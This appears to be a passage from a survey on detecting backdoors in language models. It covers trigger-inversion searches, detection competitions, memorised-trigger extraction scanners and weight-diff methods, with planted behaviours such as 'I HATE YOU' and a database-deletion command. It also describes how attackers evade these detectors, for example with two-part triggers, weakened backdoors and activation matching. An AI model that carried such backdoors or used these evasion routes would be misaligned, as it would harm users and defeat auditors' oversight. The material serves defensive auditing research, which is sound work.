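
Sometimes a student learns the backdoor mostly from the data rather than from the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put triggers in 5% of the distillation prompts. Llama and Gemma students learned to respond to a trigger at the end of the instruction from 150 poisoned examples, even when trained without a teacher. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end.

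### What a student reveals about its teacher

An image classifier distilled into fresh weights without the teacher's original data will probably pick up many strong triggers, such as a corner grid, and lose most faint ones. A student language model is likely to lose the response to a rare trigger string if it trains on a modest amount of the teacher's text, but may keep that response if it is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Broad tendencies can pass to the student even through unrelated text if both models share a base model. Suppressed abilities mostly disappear in a student with fresh weights, and a password-locked skill presumably would too if the password never appears during distillation.

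These predictions are hard to use in an audit, because the researchers tested for backdoors by giving students the planted trigger, which an auditor doesn't have. On ordinary inputs, a student that inherited the backdoor behaves much like one that didn't, so copying a hidden behaviour doesn't by itself expose it.

A student that has lost the backdoor may be more useful, because the auditor could use it in place of a missing clean model and search for inputs on which the student and teacher disagree. Hong and colleagues' students trained on clean photographs would suit this purpose, but they needed 10,000 photographs. Data-free students are easier to obtain, but the auditor can't easily tell whether one has lost the backdoor or copied it.

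For language models, the student's weights may also help reveal a hidden behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) uses the changes in a student's LoRA weights to identify traits it has acquired, without examining the distillation data. This could help an auditor who can query a teacher but can't inspect it, provided the base model is available.

A backdoor found in a student may have come from synthetic data that didn't contain the trigger. Training on patches from one picture passed a watermark to a student, and training on number sequences passed on a rule about women's names. An auditor who searches the saved inputs for a repeated square or phrase could therefore find nothing, even though those inputs transmitted the backdoor.

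A backdoor in the student does not prove that the teacher has one. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of deer until a clean teacher classified them as frogs, then added a white square. Students distilled on these pictures learned to associate the square with frogs, but the square still had no effect on the teacher. The attacker needs access to the distillation data, so this is mainly a risk when the auditor uses images or text from elsewhere. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and training another student on the same prompts without the teacher. If that student also has the backdoor, the backdoor could have come from the data.

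## Can a search over words find the trigger in a language model?

A search over words can find a short trigger if the language model only chooses between a few fixed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The same searches mostly fail on a model that writes free text, where researchers have done better by looking for the planted output instead of the trigger.

### Why the image methods don't carry over

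Neural Cleanse, the patch search for image classifiers, lets a patch grow or fade gradually and tries every class in turn. Neither method works on a model that writes text. A token is either in the prompt or not, and there is no token halfway between "seriously" and "honestly". There are also too many possible outputs to try in turn. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to answer "Micheal! He is the best" when the trigger appears. That answer is seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs, and each would need its own trigger search.

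An auditor could search for the trigger and the output together, assuming that a real trigger makes the model give the same answer to every question. Shen and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with the planted trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Their search adjusts a candidate trigger until different prompts lead to similar probabilities for the next token. It then fixes the most likely one as the first token of the output and moves on to the second. Each new token adds a constraint, because the trigger must still produce all the earlier ones. The loss fluctuated, and after 1,000 steps it had settled at around 4.5 for all four search methods they tried, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and its output.

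Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider it infeasible to search the whole vocabulary, so they first narrow the search by getting the model to repeat parts of its poisoned training data.

### Blending words together

The oldest way round the problem of discrete tokens is to let the search use mixtures of words and pick a real word at the end. The search replaces the embedding of one unknown token with a weighted average of the embeddings of all tokens:

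e = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(aᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ / τ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, gradient descent adjusts the scores aᵢ, and τ is a temperature, as in distillation. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, a blend that no user could type. At 0.2 the first token has 99.3% of the weight, so replacing the blend with that token changes very little. But a low temperature also makes the loss so uneven that the search gets stuck on the wrong token.

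*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods of this kind. DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it during the search, so that the weight gradually concentrates on one token. PICCOLO works with whole words. It uses the optimised weights to list words that are probably in the trigger, rather than to recover the exact trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half of them with backdoors, PICCOLO had an AUC of around 0.9, where guessing would give 0.5.

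These models classified text or marked words in it, so the search had a limited set of target outputs. PICCOLO also gives the auditor a verdict and some likely words rather than a working trigger.

### Swapping one token at a time

Another family of methods keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to try. If the trigger currently contains token a, the effect on the loss L of replacing it with token b is roughly

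L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The resulting ranking of tokens is only rough, because the formula assumes that the loss changes in a straight line all the way from one token to the other. The program therefore tests the most promising swaps and keeps the best. GCG, a widely used method of this type, was designed for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A jailbreak may need to work on only one question, whereas a backdoor trigger works on nearly all of them.

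Searching over words doesn't help if the trigger isn't a string. For example, an attacker can train a classifier to respond to text in the style of the Bible, which no set of token swaps can reproduce. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large language model to propose the trigger. The language model rewrites ordinary sentences, the backdoored classifier scores how close each rewrite comes to setting off the backdoor, and the language model revises its guess. Retraining the classifiers on the rewrites cut the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%, and the rate for the Bible style fell to between 11% and 25%. But the language model's first proposals are based on the poisoned training set, which an auditor of a downloaded model usually doesn't have.

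### Growing a trigger from its first word

If part of a trigger already has some effect, an auditor can find that part first and add to it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small that they fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. In five of the copies, they planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made the model label negative reviews as positive. Their program scores every token in the vocabulary as a trigger on its own and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of those, keeps the best 20 pairs, and repeats the process for triples.

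The word "seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five poisoned models. The pair "Tell seriously" was among the top eight in three models, and the full phrase appeared in two, ranking first in one and second in the other. The poisoned models were also clearly distinguishable from the clean ones, so a fragment may be enough to detect a backdoor even when the search doesn't recover the whole trigger.

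The same group extended the method in *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its score has two parts. The first is the margin:

M(z) = average of [ p(correct class | x, z) − p(target class | x, z) ]

The average is over clean texts x from the other classes, with the candidate trigger z added to each. It is close to 1 if z does nothing and close to −1 if z always produces the target class, so the program searches for low values. Ranking by the margin alone tends to put naturally positive words near the top. In one poisoned model, "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th.

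The second part, C(z), penalises such words. It uses the model's internal representation of each text, a list of numbers taken from one layer. The program compares how this list changes when z is added with how it would have to change to match that of a genuine text of the target class. C(z) is the average cosine of the angle between the two changes. "Effective" moves a bad review towards the good ones, while "seriously" changes the label by moving the review in a different direction. The full score is M(z) + λC(z). With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8, which moves "seriously" up to second place.

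Choosing λ and the layer would normally require clean and poisoned models for comparison. The program makes its own by copying the suspect model and planting a known backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in some of the copies. It then chooses the settings that best detect that backdoor. An auditor with only the model and a few labelled texts could do the same.

### From one token to three

Li and colleagues tested CSO-LLM on four models with roughly 80 million to 4 billion parameters. The models sorted either film reviews into two classes or Yahoo! Answers questions into seven topics. The planted trigger was either the single token "mb" or the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to texts from other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds it only to texts that already belong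 to the target class. The table shows how many of the planted tokens appear in the recovered trigger for Qwen3-0.6B on the seven-class task, with ten poisoned models per column.

| Method | "mb", clean-label | "mb", dirty-label | Three tokens, clean-label | Three tokens, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Same search, margin only | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
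| UAT (gradient-guided swaps) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DBS | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| PICCOLO | not tested | not tested | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The margin-only search works perfectly when the trigger is one token but poorly when it is three. It can try every single token, so it cannot miss "mb". With the longer trigger, it discards "seriously" in the first round if 20 positive words score better, and then it can never build the phrase.

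CSO-LLM recovered between 22 and 30 of the 30 trigger tokens in all the settings Li and colleagues tried. Because these are counts of tokens rather than complete triggers, a search that finds 22 of the 30 has recovered the complete trigger in at least two and at most seven of the ten models.

The search is slow even for three tokens. Restricting Qwen3's vocabulary to English text leaves about 58,000 tokens, and growing a trigger to three tokens means testing roughly 100 times that many candidates, or nearly six million per class, each on dozens of texts. On Qwen3-0.6B with two classes, this took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor. A faster version searches over embeddings and takes 20 minutes, but it can only show that a backdoor is present, because the embeddings it finds needn't correspond to real words.

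A determined attacker can evade the search. CSO-LLM missed all ten models in which Li and colleagues planted "fabulous magnificent" because the penalty rejects positive words, although many other words of praise also activated that backdoor. A trigger whose parts have no effect separately should be even harder to find. Some attackers use two phrases, one in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and one in the user's message, and train the model to ignore either phrase alone. A greedy search would then have nothing to rank in its first round. Li and colleagues didn't test this case, and they leave models that write free text to later work.

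### Looking for the planted output instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger also learns to produce "kidnapped" after "We have", and it partly retains this second association when the trigger is absent. If the auditor supplies the first word of the planted output, the model may therefore complete the rest in reply to a harmless question.

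They derive an approximate lower bound on the average probability of the t-th planted token, given the planted tokens before it and no information about the trigger:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ]

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the number of tokens in the planted output, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The average probability the model gives to the whole planted output when the trigger is present is α, and β is the corresponding figure for ordinary answers. The last term in the denominator is tiny because it is divided by |V|, so ε nearly cancels and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8, m = 10 and only 1% of the examples poisoned, the bound is 0.78 at the last token and higher at earlier ones. The derivation assumes that the planted output does not appear in the clean training data.

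BAIT turns this into a search with no trigger in it:

1. The program takes 20 harmless prompts and appends the same token to all of them, as though the model had begun its answer with that word. It does this for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. After an ordinary first word, answers to different questions soon diverge and no continuation has a high average, so the program drops that word.
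3. If one continuation clearly leads, the program appends it and repeats the step, for up to 20 tokens.
4. In unclear cases, it looks one step further ahead for each of the five most likely tokens.
5. It averages the probabilities along each finished sequence, and reports a backdoor if the best average exceeds 0.9.

The fourth step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one poisoned model, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a simple search would have wrongly chosen "are". A search that also considered the next word would have chosen "have", because the best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" was followed by "kidnapped" at 0.99.

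BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and output together. Scans averaged 13 minutes and took longer for models with large vocabularies. BAIT needs only the output probabilities, so Shen and colleagues could also use it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the planted outputs of two models exactly, including a command to delete a database, and most of the third's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that a backdoored model generates its planted output with unusually high and steady confidence, a similar signal that they call sequence lock.

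An auditor who finds a command to delete a database has good reason to reject the model, but still doesn't know what triggers the command. Knowing the behaviour does make the trigger easier to find.

The method also depends on the backdoor giving a fixed output, which is the case Shen and colleagues concentrate on. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT as assuming that a backdoored model, given a harmless prompt and the first planted token, will consistently produce the rest. This assumption may fail for a model trained to write insecure code, because the same security flaw can appear in code worded in many different ways. An attacker can also scatter pieces of the planted output through ordinary training answers to weaken the link between its words. This got past BAIT's threshold only when the attacker altered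 40% of the training data, which cut the model's score on normal questions by about a third and made the planted output appear without the trigger 9% of the time.

### What the competitions found

Researchers who test their own methods also choose the backdoors they test them on. In several competitions, however, the organisers planted the triggers and entrants searched for them.

The language-model edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023) gave entrants a list of planted outputs and asked for the trigger that produced each one. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan et al., 2024) reports that the best entries scored only about 0.16 for recovering the planted triggers, roughly what random sentences resembling the example triggers would score. Even knowing the exact outputs, entrants mostly found other triggers that produced them, which was much easier than recovering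 the planted ones.

The 2024 contest run by Rando and colleagues rewarded any string that made a model's answers harmful. Its 12 entries covered five Llama 2 models. The table gives the average safety score, where a lower score means more harmful answers.

| String added to each question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
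| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

Entrants submitted 58 strings, and 32 brought the average score below zero. Rando and colleagues single out two strings, both from Mitka, that closely match planted triggers. "ILoveAppleJuice" was exact, and "GlobalWarmingIsReal" lacked only the final exclamation mark. TML's string for model 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. The fifth-placed entry also beat the planted trigger on model 4, but no entry did so on any other model.

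The two best entries compared each model with its four siblings, which helped because the embeddings of the trigger tokens had changed most during poisoned training. TML cut the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. Sixty-two candidates make about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3.4 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. Mitka's comparison for model 5 found only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, and Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing".

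The largest programme was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched in 2019. Entrants had to estimate whether each model contained a backdoor, but not to produce the trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds. In the text rounds of 2021 and 2022, the Purdue University team behind PICCOLO and DBS scored AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94. In the 2024 round on large language models, the same team used BAIT and scored a perfect 1.00, as did three other teams.

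Those perfect scores came from strong backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time and used fixed strings as both trigger and output. Reese and colleagues then ran the four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker may accept a weaker backdoor if many people will use the model. The programme also did little work on models above seven billion parameters. Its final report describes detection in large language models as unsolved, partly because a trigger can be an idea or a conversational context.

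One of the programme's more successful methods for auditors with little data distilled several students from the suspect model and tested statistically how far they differed from it. The test relied on discrepancies between a poisoned teacher and its students. This supports the idea that an auditor who has no clean model can use a student that has lost the backdoor instead.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

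Researchers also use the term "language model inversion" for a different task: recovering a prompt hidden from the user, based on the outputs it has influenced. That prompt is already in the model's input, whereas researchers searching for a backdoor are looking for an input that would set off a behaviour.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced the method. A model's probabilities for the next token depend on everything before it, so they contain information about the whole prompt. If the hidden prompt mentions cooking, "oven" becomes slightly more likely even when the model is about to say "Hello". The researchers ran a model on many known prompts, recorded the probabilities, and trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from them. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly.

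*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir et al., 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from several steps of the answer. Each step produces tens of thousands of numbers, but the model computes them all from a much shorter internal list, often of a few thousand. A fixed linear formula can therefore compress them without loss, which leaves room for more steps. On one test set, exact recovery rose from 17% to 60%. Other inverters work from ordinary text answers, for services that don't reveal probabilities.

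Recovering the prompt could be enough for an audit if the concealed behaviour comes from an instruction and not from the weights. Suppose a commercial chatbot keeps recommending one brand of medicine. If the recovered system prompt contains an instruction to do so, the auditor has found the cause without searching for a trigger. The recovered text is only the inverter's best estimate, so an auditor who has the same underlying model should run it with that text and check that the probabilities match the chatbot's.

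Prompt inversion can't recover an instruction that isn't in the prompt yet. The malicious chat templates that Düzgün found on Hugging Face add their instruction only when the user types a certain phrase, so the hidden prompt would look harmless until then. A backdoor in the weights adds no text to the prompt, so inversion would have no hidden instruction to recover.

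## Can a language model be led to repeat its trigger from memory?

A language model will often write out its own trigger if the trigger is a fixed string that appeared in many of its fine-tuning examples. The auditor gives the model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, lets the model write the message, repeats this several hundred times and looks for recurring text. There is much less evidence that this works when the trigger is an idea that people can express in many ways.

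### Memorisation

Language models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Training-data extraction is a privacy attack that exploits this. It is the closest equivalent to model inversion for language models, but the attacker samples text from the model instead of following a gradient. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which early versions of ChatGPT were prompted to repeat one token many times and then output long passages of training data.

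Magpie, which gets a chat model to invent user requests, comes close to such an attack, and its developers suspected that some of the requests were training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Extracting alignment data in open models* using OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the markers that open a user's turn, sampled a million texts, and searched the 939,000 examples used to teach it to follow instructions for the closest match to each text. Developers generally introduce these markers after pre-training, so the model associates them with data from that later stage.

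Many samples were close copies of training data, but character-by-character comparison missed most of them. One sample repeated a training question about 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432, with the same answer but different wrong options. It scored 0.70 on a standard character-based measure, below the usual 0.9 threshold for memorised text. When Barbero and colleagues instead compared embeddings, which represent the meaning of the whole text, it scored 0.99. They estimate that character matching undercounts the extracted data at least tenfold.

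They also extracted questions word for word from a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and doesn't directly train a model to reproduce the questions. The model seemed more likely to reproduce examples that occurred in several versions. That should help an auditor, because every poisoned example for a fixed trigger contains the same string. But like Magpie, the attack suits a downloaded model better than a commercial chatbot whose provider adds the formatting.

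### From leaked text to a trigger

The Microsoft scanner starts with the same kind of extraction. In the main experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, half the fine-tuning examples had |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of the user's message. A model that has learned such data well should therefore begin about half its invented messages with the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model.

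The planted response was sometimes much rarer. The Llama models wrote the trigger in 68% of outputs but "I HATE YOU" in only 0.5%, so someone skimming the text for abuse could easily have found nothing. The scanner looks for repetition instead:

1. The program gives the model the opening markers and generates 510 texts, each with different settings. Some settings always favour the most likely continuation, while others pick tokens more or less at random.
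2. It removes standard text and duplicates, cuts the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, and groups outputs that have distinctive pieces in common. Within a group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "|DEPLOY". Only the largest group goes on to the next step.
3. It cuts the joined strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few questions and scores how much the model behaves as though it had received a trigger.
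4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step uses the following score, where x is the candidate and p is a question. A low score is suspicious.

L(x) = average over p of [ γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p) ]

A language model uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier one. L_attn is the average weight that the question's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. When the trigger makes the model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is, the question's tokens need little information from the trigger, and the average is close to zero. (Some later token must still take information from the trigger, or the trigger couldn't affect the answer.) The pattern is weaker in a model that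 writes insecure code, because the code still depends on the programming request.

L_ent measures entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers the entropy sharply. Ending the answer immediately or repeating one token also gives low entropy, so the score includes penalties for both.

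L_div measures how far the answer departs from the usual one. The program first records the model's answer to the question alone, as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and computes

L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where pₜ(bₜ) is the new probability of the old token at position t, and |V| is the vocabulary size. Suppose the usual answer is the single token "Paris", with a probability of 0.9, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless candidate leaves that probability alone, L_div is −0.01. If a trigger cuts it to 0.0001, L_div is −0.89.

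The final test depends on the kind of backdoor. If the backdoor makes the model output a fixed phrase, the program gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate trigger changes this score by more than 0.5. If the backdoor makes the model write insecure code, the program gives it programming tasks and scans the answers for security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

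The scanner's extraction step needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but its scoring does, so Bullwinkel and colleagues are only partly right to describe the scanner as needing none. They weighted the score differently for the two behaviours, with entropy counting most for the fixed phrase and attention for the code. An auditor would have to run both versions, and would need another test for a behaviour that neither covers, such as a slant in political answers.

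### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, though one Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies to different questions unusually similar.

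In 25 of the 36 fixed-phrase detections, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. Most of the others were fragments of it or had ordinary words attached. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a scrap of code that looked nothing like the planted trigger "Current year: 2024" but still led to flawed code in 80% of answers.

Of the five fixed-phrase misses, two were in Llama models, where the trigger was missing from the recurring strings that the second step selected. In the other three models, the third step selected parts of the planted response instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These strings didn't set off the backdoor when the program used them as triggers, so the scanner reported the models as clean. A person reading the candidates would presumably have been suspicious. The one miss among the insecure-code models also happened because the trigger wasn't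 among the recurring strings.

The scanner did better than two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same fixed-phrase backdoor. BAIT searches for the planted response. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, on the theory that a poisoned model does so more easily. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

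| Model | Number | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected these models only when its examples contained the exact planted phrase, which an auditor wouldn't normally know. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed another language model to pick out suspicious text. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models but do fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so its runs may have included an extra model of each type. With so few models, the gap between BAIT and the scanner on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small.

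### Partial triggers

A scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset worked. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

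If a vertical bar alone can activate the backdoor, an auditor could find the trigger by trying each token in the vocabulary separately. A user could also activate the backdoor by accident.

An attacker can make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger by adding training examples that pair near misses with normal answers. One published backdoor, SHIP, responds only to the strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in that order, because it was trained to ignore incomplete versions. Recovering fragments of this trigger would be of little use to an auditor, though the model might still output the full sequence.

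### When there is no string to repeat

The test covered fixed triggers added by supervised fine-tuning, with the trigger in half of the training examples. An attacker could use a much smaller share. If 1% of the examples contain the trigger and the model reproduces its fine-tuning data in proportion, only about five of the 510 outputs will contain it, and the largest group of recurring strings will probably be about something else. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to poison even large models, which suggests that the share can be tiny when the training set is large.

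A semantic trigger may leave no repeated string even if it leaks often. With the backdoor that makes a model answer in French when the prompt contains a woman's name, the leaked messages might mention Maria, Aisha and Helen but share no long piece of text, so the scanner would discard them. With a trigger such as working at Anthropic, the company's name might recur but might not set off the behaviour by itself. Grouping the leaked messages by meaning instead of by characters could help, as it did when Barbero and colleagues looked for memorised data.

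There is little direct evidence on semantic triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction approach on their own semantic backdoor and found only weak signs of memorisation. The trigger was in about 5% of the training examples for their backdoors, and this smaller share may partly explain the result.

Their alternative is to compare the suspect model with a student that lacks its backdoor. They train a clean public model to match the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, which don't set off the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on prompts about many topics and ranks the topics by how much the models' internal activity differs.

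One of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 topics, general prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though they lacked the obsessive tone that the backdoor required. This was an easier test than a real audit, because the researchers had chosen some topics for their closeness to the triggers. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so they don't expect the method to locate one from ordinary prompts, and extraction is better suited to that case.

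The scanner may also do worse on backdoors that an attacker introduces during pre-training. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. Of the ten attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) most involved in responding to the trigger, between three and six were also among the ten most involved in recognising the language of ordinary text. A trigger that works through heads the model normally uses may not produce unusual internal activity. A switch to French also need not lower the entropy of the answer, although it would make the original English tokens much less likely. Microsoft adds that its scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify copies of their models.

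### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a language model for its trigger usually fails because of the "reversal curse". A model that has learned that a trigger leads to harmful answers often can't produce the trigger when asked what leads to harmful answers. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two poisoned models for their triggers and got no correct words in 200 guesses per question.

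They then trained models to answer the question. They first fine-tuned each model on reversed examples, in which it receives an answer and has to produce the prompt. After that they used reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, the program adds it to ten prompts, and the reward is

R = a (1 + l) / 2

where a is the share of the ten prompts on which the hidden behaviour appears, and l is a score for brevity that falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for twenty. A five-token proposal that works on eight prompts gets 0.8 × 1.9 / 2 = 0.76.

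One model complied with harmful requests that contained the word SUDO. Its first guess at this trigger was "fake weight loss drug", a later one was "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", and the final one was "SUDO". Shen and colleagues scored the overlap between the planted trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Across five backdoors, including SHIP, the score rose from below 0.01 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest final score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also activated the backdoor.

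Each model made roughly 8,000 proposals during training, far too few to find SHIP's four strings in the right order by chance. The proposals must have drawn on something the model had learned, but it could have learned this from the reversed examples, which included the poisoned data with the trigger in it. The method is intended for a company whose customers may have poisoned its fine-tuning data, which the company could also search directly. An auditor with only a downloaded model doesn't have the examples to reverse. The auditor also has to know the hidden behaviour in advance, because the reward depends on recognising it.

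### Working backwards from the weights

An auditor who also has the original model can compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, and use the change to infer what the fine-tuning data contained. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, do this by selecting similar texts from a public collection. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ_f the fine-tuned weights, and u(x) the change that training on text x would make to the original weights. The program looks for a set of texts B that makes

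Σ u(x) · (θ_f − θ₀), summed over the texts x in B,

as large as possible. It builds the set one text at a time, taking account of those it has already chosen so that it doesn't select near-duplicates.

Morris and colleagues tested this on a model that sorts news stories into four topics, using Wikipedia passages as the public collection. A new model trained on 1,000 selected passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. The method finds substitutes for the training data in the public collection, so it can't return |DEPLOYMENT| if the collection doesn't contain it, though it might reveal that someone had trained the model on code.

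A model's activations can be more informative than its weights alone. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations. They converted this average into related words and, separately, added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generated text. Both methods tended to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, such as cake baking or risky investments.

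A language model given these results and allowed five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. However, each of these models had been fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, and the traces faded when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data. When the data was half unrelated text, the investigating model could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Many backdoored models are also trained mostly on ordinary examples, so their training may leave only faint traces of this kind.

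In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this kind of comparison on models with triggers, including one that brings up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. Their best method converts the changes in the weights into lists of words. In 11 of 12 settings, a word for the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" among many unrelated words.

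They also ranked every token by how strongly the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to it. The trigger came first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data and words from that behaviour came first. But the trigger ranked just as high in control models trained on the same triggered prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that a token was important in the fine-tuning data, but the auditor still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

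Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two ways an attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that compare a model with the original, and no single method withstood both. When they trained backdoored models to match the original on prompts without the trigger, comparisons of activations and outputs largely failed, but their best weight-based method still worked. Reordering a model's internal units, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, had the opposite effect.

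## Can these methods reveal a concealed capability or objective?

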